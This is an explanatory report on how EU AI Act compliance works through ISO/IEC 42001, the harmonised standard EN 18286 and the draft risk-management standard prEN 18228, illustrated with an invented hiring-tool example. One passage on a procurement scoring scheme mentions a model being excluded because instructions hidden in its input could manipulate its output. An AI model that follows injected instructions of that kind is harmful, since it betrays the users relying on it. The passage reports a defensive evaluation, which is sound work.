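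The same would be true of the chain. Suppose a woman who took three years off to care for her children complains that the assistant never recommends her. If the management system works, the chain will have records of which version of the model read her CV, whether anyone tested it after the May update and who accepted the remaining difference of 2 points. It can then look for other applicants with the same problem. Without those records, it could hardly tell whether her rejection was fair or one of hundreds of similar mistakes.

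This is a strong argument for keeping the system, but it depends on a measurement that can fail. In the lending example, the investigation starts because the company chose a threshold of 0.80 and tested against it. If the chain never measures how the assistant describes men and women, biased descriptions will not trigger a correction, however good its other records are. Correction also comes too late for some people. If the problem began in May and an auditor found it in November, the assistant would already have handled about 10,000 applications.

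Several proposals therefore combine the management standard with an examination of the system itself. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) concerns AI that controls physical machines. It starts with the findings of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's security, without changing the audit result. The paper applies the method to a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi, which illustrates the method but can't show that it would have prevented the incident. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that guides assessors through the technical properties of a single application. The chain could use such a catalogue to examine version B and keep the results as evidence in its management system.

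A buyer can also give a supplier's certificate limited weight. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) proposes a scoring scheme for companies choosing a language model for software development. The provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts towards "operational maturity", a category worth 15% of the score, while robustness and cybersecurity are worth 25%. Some failures exclude a model whatever its total. In a small pilot with two models, one scored 7.13 out of 10 but was excluded because instructions hidden in its input could manipulate its output. A certificate can therefore help decide between two acceptable models, but it can't make up for a failure that rules a model out.

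## How a European standard becomes legal evidence of compliance

A regulator can decide how much weight to give an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a harmonised standard has a stronger effect. This is a European standard that a body such as CEN or CENELEC writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The AI Act got its first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the Commission's first request.

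### From a legal requirement to a citation

The EU has divided the work of regulating products between lawmakers and standards bodies since 1985. Lawmakers write essential requirements in general terms, and standards supply the technical detail. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
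|---|---|---|
| Essential requirement | European Parliament and member states | Article 17 of the AI Act, adopted in June 2024 |
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Drafting | The joint committee JTC 21 | Working Group 2, on operational aspects |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | From 30 October 2025 |
| Approval | National standards bodies | Adopted on 12 July 2026 |
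| Assessment | European Commission | Completed before the citation |
| Citation | European Commission | Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, applicable from 14 October 2026 |
| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | Possible since the citation |

The dates of adoption and citation come from Digital Policy Alert, an online register of digital regulation. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

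The AI Act was still a draft when the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request, so the experts began writing standards for a law that could change. The 2025 request matched the final text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers and explain the law to the experts. CEN and CENELEC must also report on their progress every six months.

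In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies accept comments from anyone, and the committee revises the text. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote on the final version.

The Commission assesses the result against a checklist it has agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests and avoid interpreting the law. These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law is as general as Article 15. A standard that required hiring tools to find 90% of qualified applicants would be interpreting the word "appropriate", while one that let each provider pick a figure would leave room for arbitrary choices. Under the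 checklist, requirements should also concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. This criterion suits a standard for plugs better than one for quality management, which covers how a company works.

If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard, but it can exclude part of the standard from the presumption. In 2015, for instance, it restricted its citation of a standard for earth-moving machinery, so that following one rule on what the driver can see gave no presumption of safety. A company therefore needs to read the citation as well as the standard.

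A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What EN 18286 covers

A harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the articles listed there. In EN 18286, the annex reportedly lists only Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1), so the standard's legal effect is much narrower than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything".

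Article 17(1) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system with thirteen elements. They include a strategy for complying with the AI Act, procedures for design, testing and data management, a risk management system, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and a clear division of responsibilities. Article 11(1) requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date.

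Suppose the software company behind version A, the CV-scoring classifier, has a written procedure for testing every new version on 2,000 past applications. EN 18286 can help the company show that the procedure is adequate, but it doesn't establish that the tool is accurate enough or treats people with a career gap acceptably. EN 18286 is a process standard, and the AI Act's requirements for the tool itself are in other articles. Risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity each need further standards, including the drafts prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18283 on bias.

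If the retail chain counts as the provider of version B, the assistant built on a rented language model, Article 17 applies to the chain. It would need a procedure for managing changes to the assistant, including changes the AI company makes to the underlying model. Few retailers have run a quality management system for this kind of product, so EN 18286 may be more useful to the chain than to an established software company.

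### What the presumption does in a dispute

Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems after they go on sale, doubts that the software company tests new versions properly. The company replies that it follows EN 18286. It first has to prove this with its procedures and test records, because buying the standard doesn't show that the company follows it.

If the company succeeds, the authority must accept that the company complies with Article 17(1) unless the authority can prove otherwise. For example, the authority might discover that the company's procedure matches the standard but has repeatedly let faulty versions through. Without a cited standard, the company would have to persuade the authority that a procedure it designed itself was good enough.

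The authority might then ask about the tool's higher rejection rate for qualified people with a career gap. EN 18286 gives the company no presumption of conformity on that point, so the company has to defend its data, risk management and the tool's performance with other evidence.

Even on quality management, which Article 17 covers, the company could face a dispute over whether the presumption applies. A recital in the European Commission's later request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system, while Article 17 sets requirements for the provider. The Commission evidently thinks a standard can support a presumption for Article 17 too, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose and then cited EN 18286, but a court could disagree.

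An authority can act against an AI system that follows a standard on the grounds that the standard itself has shortcomings. If the Commission agrees, it starts the procedure used for formal objections.

The presumption applies only to the law that the standard supports. The EU's Court of Justice applied this limit in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had bought crushed stone to lay beneath a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The builder sued the supplier under ordinary sales law. Under EU rules, stone made to the harmonised standard was presumed fit for use, but the Court held that this presumption did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality.

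By the same reasoning, following EN 18286 would not protect the software company from a retailer that sued for breach of contract. It also would not stop a rejected applicant from bringing a discrimination claim, although a judge might regard the company's records as useful evidence.

Harmonised standards can also determine who checks a system. Under Article 43 as first adopted, the provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can do its own assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or official substitutes. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system. Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems either way, so for them the main benefit of applying the standards is the shift in the burden of proof.

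### Working without a harmonised standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that complies with the AI Act in another way has more to document. Its technical documentation must describe in detail how it has met each requirement and list any other standards it has used.

The software company might base its bias tests on ISO/IEC TS 12791, the technical specification on treating unwanted bias. It would have to explain why the method suited its tool, why it chose its limit for differences between groups and what the tests found. The authority could accept this explanation, but it would not have to presume that the tool complied. The company might learn only during an inspection that the authority expected something stricter.

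Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, as a fallback. It can do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or pay too little attention to fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Following common specifications brings the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. But a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes them less voluntary than a standard.

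The Commission has been reluctant to use this power, partly because JTC 21 has industry expertise that the Commission would otherwise have to find elsewhere. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but guidance does not create a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows it has less legal certainty.

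### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC published their AI management standard in December 2023, more than two and a half years before CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286. Citing the ISO/IEC standard for Article 17 would have saved a lot of time, and companies were already paying for certification to it. The Commission considered this but rejected the idea because it found "foundational differences" between the two standards in their concept of risk and the aims of their management systems.

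ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk in relation to the organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it only in terms of harm. Suppose the software company could increase sales by releasing a new version of its tool a month early, before it finishes testing the tool on applicants with career gaps. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must consider the effects on applicants, but it can weigh them against its commercial aims using criteria it wrote. The quality management system required by Article 17 must ensure that the company complies with the AI Act, so higher sales can't make up for an unmet requirement.

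Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, so the company could not leave version A out of it, although ISO/IEC 42001 would allow that exclusion.

| Part of Article 17(1) | What ISO/IEC 42001 gives the software company | What the company may still need |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | A commitment to meet legal requirements | Rules for deciding when a change to the tool requires a new conformity assessment |
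| Risk management | Criteria and treatment plans based on its own objectives | A process aimed at harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Monitoring after sale | Checks on its system and controls | A plan for collecting evidence from the retailers that use the tool |
| Serious incidents | A plan for telling users about incidents | A procedure for notifying the authority, normally within 15 days |

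The last row matters even for software that cannot physically injure anyone, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If the company found that an update had made version A discriminate against women, it might have to tell the authority as well as its customers.

The Commission was right not to cite ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood. Otherwise, companies could have gained a legal presumption of compliance from a management system whose scope and goals they had largely chosen themselves. But companies already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 now have to adapt their procedures to a second standard, and those preparing for the AI Act had to wait for one.

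### Late standards and a later law

The 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025 for CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards, but they had delivered none by then. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools and most other high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, which left companies little time to read the standards and change their products.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure by allowing a standard approved at the enquiry stage to be published without the usual formal vote. They also set up a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts.

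The change drew objections about consensus and control. A small group can write faster partly because fewer people have to agree. The larger working groups, which include consumer and trade union representatives, would receive its drafts only for information and final comments. Without a formal vote, national bodies also lose the chance to reject a text after seeing how the committee has revised it. For example, if an enquiry draft required tests on people with career gaps and the committee weakened this to a recommendation in response to comments, a national body that had voted for the original wording could not vote against the revision.

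CEN-CENELEC responded in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the process would remain open because every draft would still go to public enquiry. The enquiry is a safeguard, but the drafting group has already settled the standard's structure by then, so commenters can more easily correct a clause than persuade the committee to start again with a different approach.

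Even with the shorter procedure, the standards were too late for the original date of 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 three weeks before that date, and its citation took effect about ten weeks after it. If the EU had kept to its timetable, the duties would have started with no harmonised standard in force.

The EU instead postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the old deadline. Duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machines and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later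 than planned.

The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. A slow committee could then have delayed the duties, and companies with employees on the committee would have had a reason to go slowly. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which remove that incentive.

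Supporters of the postponement have a reasonable case. A company that builds its procedures before the standards exist may have to rebuild them, and a small provider can hardly afford to do the work twice. But the delay also affects people who apply for jobs. The retail chain handles 20,000 applications a year, so it will handle about 26,700 during the 16-month delay. The GDPR and non-discrimination law protect those applicants in the meantime, but neither requires the software company to carry out the risk management or keep the technical documentation that the AI Act requires.

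The delay may last longer for existing products. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The software company could therefore keep version A exempt by selling it before December 2027 and not changing its design significantly. A provider that keeps improving its tool will lose the exemption sooner.

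### Who writes the standards

Because a cited standard shifts the burden of proof, the people who write it have some influence over what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, argues that companies have too much of that influence. The group counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the committee (Euronews, 2025). Civil society accounted for 9%. Microsoft and IBM each had four members, and Google had at least three.

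The European Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry was in the majority. It saw this as part of how standards work, because they are highly technical and need industry's knowledge. A year later, it cited a questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, which suggested that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

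The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's count had described themselves as independent, the share of members from industry would fall from 55% to 38%. A consultant may work for an AI company, a government or no particular client, so neither figure is reliable without a list of clients. The questionnaire's results also depend on who chose to answer it.

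Influence depends on who leads the work as well as on how many people take part. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness task group, which publishes ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help more people take part. The EU gives such organisations modest funding. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in every field, while a large technology company can pay several engineers to attend meetings about AI alone.

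The consumer organisation BEUC has a more basic objection than the one about membership. It argues in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that lawmakers should not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies, and that EU laws should be specific enough to leave those bodies little discretion. With the CV tool, for example, engineers can work out how to measure the difference in rejection rates between people with and without a career gap. But whether a difference of 2 percentage points is acceptable is a question of fairness, which experience in software engineering does not qualify them to answer for the public.

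The Commission checks the finished standard as a safeguard. It cannot interfere with technical content that fits the law, but it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short. This power is more effective against a standard that contradicts the AI Act than against one that leaves a difficult choice to the provider, because a law written in general terms may allow that too.

### Who may read them

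CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that hold the copyright in their standards, which their national members sell. That arrangement became harder to defend after *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice also held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The Court therefore had the power to interpret the standard for crushed stone, even though a private body had written it. The Court relied partly on the Commission's supervision of the process, which it described as detailed monitoring.

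If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it without paying. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission and found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

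Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to extend this principle to the drafting of the AI standards. In July 2025, it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring transparency. It asked for the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents to be published, and for rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's expert groups.

The Commission gave several reasons for refusing. It argued that the ruling on access applies only after a standard is cited, because a draft has no legal effect. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Finally, it said that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive it of their expertise.

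The argument about conflicts of interest is correct, but it addresses only part of the complaint. The Commission could seek publication of each expert's employer without excluding anyone. It cannot easily check the committee's balance itself at present, because JTC 21's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert but not where the expert works. The committee's code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

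Because access is limited, critics can't read the minutes or find out who proposed a clause while they still have a chance to change the standard, before it is cited. The public enquiry gives them one opportunity to comment on the draft. Once the standard is cited, they can read the whole text, but they need a formal objection or a revision to change it.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, questioned whether the case law supported the Commission's position. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Court ruled on finished standards and did not decide whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. A future case could therefore decide that question either way.

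In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She also recognised the Commission's efforts to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

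The decision supports the Commission on oversight and, to some extent, Corporate Europe Observatory on secrecy. It doesn't force anyone to publish anything, because the Ombudsman can't give binding orders. Legislation could bring a more lasting change. The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written on behalf of the technology policy group OpenForum Europe. Parliament and the member states could use the new regulation to require standards bodies to publish their experts' affiliations. By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited, so a rejected job applicant can already ask the Commission for a copy, but not for the minutes of the meetings at which JTC 21 wrote it.

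## What the draft European risk-management standard asks for

EN 18286 does not settle whether version A, the CV-scoring classifier, treats people with a career gap acceptably. The draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), comes closest to addressing that question. It describes how a provider should carry out the risk management that Article 9 of the AI Act requires. Every provider must decide which risks are low enough to accept, but the draft does not set the level.

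Anyone can read the draft's contents list, introduction, scope and most of its definitions for free. The requirements begin on page 21 of 71, and a reader has to buy the draft to see more than their headings. The German-English edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), costs at least €173.40. A reader can still learn a good deal from the headings, partly because the draft closely follows ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices. The draft's scope repeats several sentences from that standard, with "providers" in place of "manufacturers".

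Suppose the software company starts a risk file for version A using only the free pages and Article 9. All the test results, limits and costs in the file are invented for this example.

### The steps and their basis in Article 9

*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), by the German engineering association VDE, describes the draft as turning Article 9 into a structured process within the provider's quality management system. The draft's clauses correspond to the article by subject as follows.

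| Clause | Subject | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Management duties, acceptability criteria, plan and file | Paragraphs 1 and 5 |
| 5 | The process over the system's life | Paragraph 2 |
| 6 | Intended purpose, misuse, hazards and estimation | Paragraph 2(a) and (b) |
| 7 | Evaluation | Paragraph 2(b) |
| 8 | Testing | Paragraphs 6 to 8 |
| 9 | Controls and the residual risk from each hazard | Paragraphs 2(d), 4 and 5 |
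| 10 | Overall residual risk | Paragraph 5 |
| 11 | Review | Paragraph 2 |
| 12 | Monitoring before and after sale | Paragraph 2(c) |

Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Version A's risk file therefore does not cover a retailer paying women less after hiring them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 9 into questions for providers of hiring tools, recommends that providers list the risks within this limit and explain how they decided which to include.

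### Setting the criteria first

Clause 4 begins with management. In ISO 14971, top management sets a policy for choosing the criteria for acceptable risk, and the draft also has a heading for such a policy. The policy is more general than the criteria. For example, the software company's policy might be that no group of qualified applicants should do noticeably worse than the rest, and that staff must support every limit with evidence.

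The draft has separate processes for setting criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk. The company therefore writes two:

- For each hazard, the tool may reject qualified people in the affected group at most 3 percentage points more often than other qualified people.
- For people affected by several hazards at once, the difference may be at most 5 points.

According to a note in the draft, consultation is useful for defining these criteria. Charities, lawyers or other representatives can speak for the people affected. For example, the company might first propose a limit of 5 points for each hazard, and a charity for returning carers might persuade it to choose 3.

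The company also writes a risk management plan, which in ISO 14971 sets out who does what and when. The results go into the risk management file, the set of records the process produces. The file should include the reason for the 3-point limit, in case an authority later asks about it.

### From a hazard to a harm

Next, the company has to describe the tool's intended purpose, which is to shortlist applicants for shop jobs using a cut-off score of 70. Sales materials help define that purpose, as do instructions, so a brochure that recommended the tool "for any vacancy" would broaden the purpose and give the company more work to do.

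Reasonably foreseeable misuse means using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It can be unintentional. For example, the company expects some retailers to raise the cut-off to 85 in December, when they receive more applications than usual.

It also has to identify the characteristics of the system that affect risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the level of autonomy is one of them. Version A hides low-scoring applicants without anyone's approval, so a mistake affects the applicant unless a recruiter looks for it.

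*AI Risk Management*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the same draft, has a longer preview that includes the central definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. The draft places a "risk scenario" between the hazard and the hazardous situation. This appears to be the course of events that connects them.

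For version A, the hazard is that the tool has learned from past hiring decisions to give people lower scores for a break in employment. In the risk scenario, a retailer hides everyone who scores below 70. The hazardous situation arises when a qualified woman who spent three years caring for her children applies to that retailer. The harm occurs if the tool rejects her because of the break, interfering with her right not to be discriminated against. Separating the stages helps the company see where it can intervene. It could retrain the tool, stop retailers from hiding applicants, or have someone check the rejections.

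The draft's definition of harm suits hiring much better than the one in ISO and IEC's general safety guide, which leaves out rights. According to the draft, interference with a right "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". The woman suffers harm even if she would have failed the interview, and even if she never learns why the tool rejected her.

Article 9 also requires providers to consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups. In the draft's notes, these groups include people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, and vulnerability can be temporary, such as after losing a job. Many of version A's applicants would count as vulnerable under these notes.

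### Estimating and evaluating the risk

Like the AI Act, the draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but the definition gives no formula for combining them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents either, from its impact assessment for the AI Act to its recent guidelines. Severity doesn't have to be a number. The company rates the loss of an interview as "serious", because the applicant may need the job and has little chance to challenge the decision.

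Probability is easier to estimate. Of the retail chain's 20,000 applications a year, 2,000 come from qualified people with a career gap, and the first test found rejection rates of 18% for them and 9% for other qualified applicants. The probability that a randomly chosen applicant loses an interview because of the gap is therefore

(2,000 / 20,000) × (0.18 − 0.09) = 0.009

This comes to 180 people a year, which the company can describe as a risk of 0.9% for each applicant or as a difference of 9 percentage points for qualified people with a gap. Its criterion uses the second measure and sets a limit of 3 points, so the company has to reduce the risk.

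### Controls, in order of preference

Article 9 puts design changes first, as far as they are technically feasible, followed by safeguards and then by information and training for deployers.

The company replaces employment dates with total years of experience, which cuts the rejection rate for people with an employment gap from 18% to 13%, still 4 points above the rate for others. It then makes the software show recruiters every CV that scores up to 10 points below the cut-off, and the rate falls to 11%. The company explains in the instructions why recruiters should read those CVs properly. To deal with the December misuse, it prevents retailers from setting a cut-off above 75.

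Its file also covers a second hazard, that the tool undervalues foreign qualifications. The figures below are the extra rejections of qualified people in each group, in percentage points.

| Group or situation | First test | After redesign | After safeguards | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Foreign qualification | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Career gap, with the highest cut-off a retailer can set | 12 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
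| Career gap and foreign qualification | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Each hazard meets its own limit, but the combination fails. If 200 qualified applicants a year have both a career gap and a foreign qualification, the tool rejects 34 of them instead of 18. Article 9 requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable, so the company has to reduce the combined risk too. It sends every CV with an unfamiliar foreign qualification straight to a recruiter, and in a new test the difference in rejection rates is 4 percentage points.

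Providers have little established practice to draw on when judging whether the overall risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls overall risk acceptance underdeveloped even for the most advanced models.

Controls can also interfere with one another or with other AI Act requirements, and providers must consider this under paragraph 4. Without employment dates, for example, version A might become worse at recognising recent experience, so the company should check that version's accuracy again after the redesign.

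### How much testing is enough?

The draft has a separate clause on testing, with headings for a test plan, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reports. ISO 14971 has no equivalent clause. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems before sale against probabilistic thresholds set in advance.

A measured difference can be below the limit by luck. Suppose the company tested version A on 2,000 past applications from qualified people, 400 of them with a career gap. It found rejection rates of 11% and 9%. A one-sided 95% upper limit for the true difference is approximately

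d + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where d is the measured difference, p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. The result is 4.8 points. A test of this size therefore can't rule out a true difference well above the company's limit of 3.

With the same rates and proportions, the company would need about 3,200 qualified people with a gap and 12,800 without one to bring the upper limit down to 3 points. It could pool records from several retailers. If its criterion had required 95% confidence, none of the results in the first three rows of the table would have passed. So a limit of 3 points is incomplete unless the provider also decides how certain it needs to be that the limit is met.

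### Review and monitoring after sale

A risk management review comes before release. In ISO 14971, the manufacturer uses this review to confirm that it has carried out its plan and that the overall residual risk is acceptable.

After release, the company collects, reviews and acts on information. Suppose it repeats the career-gap test every six months. A rival retailer closes 50 stores, many of its former staff apply to the chain after a few months out of work, and the difference rises to 5 points. The company warns the retailers that use the tool, has recruiters read more of the rejected CVs and returns to the analysis of hazards. Article 9 requires this loop because providers must evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring data.

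### Two providers, two pass marks

The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". A competitor sells a tool identical to the original version A, with the same 9-point difference. The competitor's criterion is that no hazard may cause the tool to unfairly reject more than 1% of all applicants. It calculates a rate of 0.9%, so it accepts the risk and changes nothing.

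Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the test results can check them. Both providers could follow the process and conform to the standard, unless the detailed clauses exclude the competitor's way of counting. At a retailer the size of the chain, one tool would unfairly reject 40 qualified people a year because of a career gap, and the other 180.

Article 9 gives some protection against this. It is technically feasible for the competitor to replace employment dates with total experience, so an authority could argue that the competitor must do so even though it has met its own limit. But if the Commission eventually cites the standard for that part of Article 9, the authority will first have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

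There is a good case for leaving the level open, because a single figure is unlikely to suit hiring software, exam marking and a system that controls a power station. A difference of 3 points might be impossible to achieve in one field and unacceptably large in another. Medical device manufacturers have also worked for years under a standard that lets them set the limits, for products as different as thermometers and pacemakers.

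The comparison with medicine has weaknesses, however. For most medical devices above the lowest risk class, an outside body reviews the manufacturer's documentation, at least by sampling, while providers of hiring tools assess themselves. A patient who accepts the risk of a pacemaker also receives its benefit, whereas with version A the retailer saves time and the rejected applicant bears the harm. ISO 14971 includes a step for weighing benefits against risks that the manufacturer can't reduce further, but the draft's contents list has no heading for such a step.

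Manufacturers' discretion over which risks are acceptable has also caused problems in medical device regulation. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 listed this discretion among seven points on which the standard differed from EU law, which required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible.

### Why rights are harder to trade than injuries

The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. The prohibition of torture is absolute, so a provider can't set an acceptable rate of violations. Privacy is a qualified right. Protection against indirect discrimination works similarly, since an employer can sometimes justify a rule that disadvantages one group.

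The success of the justification depends on reasons as well as numbers. Forty extra rejections might be lawful if no fairer tool could do the job, while ten might be unlawful if the company could easily have avoided them. A woman whom version A unfairly rejected would get little comfort from the 1,780 qualified people with career gaps whom it let through. A safety engineer can reasonably prefer a machine that causes ten bruises to one that causes one amputation, but there is no comparable scale for adding up violations of different people's rights.

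Annex C of the draft addresses the problem, with one part on how the protection of rights varies and another on setting acceptability criteria for interference with rights. But the annex is informative, so it adds no requirements. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists a technical report on fundamental-rights impact assessment that JTC 21 is also preparing.

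The objection is strong for rights but much weaker for physical injuries, for which engineers have established measures and decades of accident records. A standard could still partly answer it without setting a universal number, by requiring providers to measure harm within the affected group instead of averaging it over everyone. The competitor would then have to justify a difference of 9 points rather than 0.9%.

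### Risk to applicants or risk to the company?

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, starts from the organisation's own objectives, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, and the organisation sets criteria to suit those objectives. The European draft has an annex on ISO 31000, and the draft's scope expressly excludes managing the risks that organisations face.

Suppose the software company expects career-gap complaints to cost it €30,000 over the life of version A, while the redesign costs €80,000. Under ISO 31000, the company chooses its own objectives. It can include fairness, but if it's concerned only with its own finances, it could keep the original tool and budget for the complaints. Under prEN 18228, the risk is the harm to the 180 applicants, so the company must count that harm even if none of them complains. The company still sets the limit on acceptable risk.

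### The companion drafts

The risk-management standard relies on other standards for technical detail. In February 2026, ETUC described a "trustworthiness framework" in two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since divided the work into five parts. The first three cover logging (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*), transparency (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*) and human oversight (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Accuracy and robustness now have separate projects (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* pages). Cybersecurity has its own draft (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*).

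| Draft | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | DIN lists a draft edition for January 2027, still under the old title |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026, with no draft listed |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | DIN gives the same start date and lists no draft |
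| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Under development in July 2026 |

The logging draft builds on the risk draft by using its definitions of hazard and harm. If a harm is irreversible, providers must ensure that logs last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. A retailer can't easily give a rejected applicant a job that someone else has taken, so version A's logs may have to last for months. Findings under the cybersecurity draft also go into the overall risk process instead of a separate one.

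The links between the draft standards are not yet settled. The risk draft refers to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework by its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but the Part 1 that went to enquiry three weeks later covers only logging. In April, *AI Agents Under EU Law* described the bias standard as one of the risk standard's normative references, which are documents a user must apply to conform. The May draft of the risk standard lists only Part 1. A provider could apparently conform to it without applying the bias standard, which would be a serious gap for a hiring tool.

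### The 2026 enquiry

The enquiry on prEN 18228 opened on 7 May 2026. The Serbian standards body, ISS, gave 6 July as the closing date, and its Finnish counterpart, SFS (2026), accepted comments until 9 July. In Germany, DIN ran a further comment period on the bilingual edition from 11 September to 11 November. The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. DIN's *AI Risk Management* project page still listed only drafts on 5 November.

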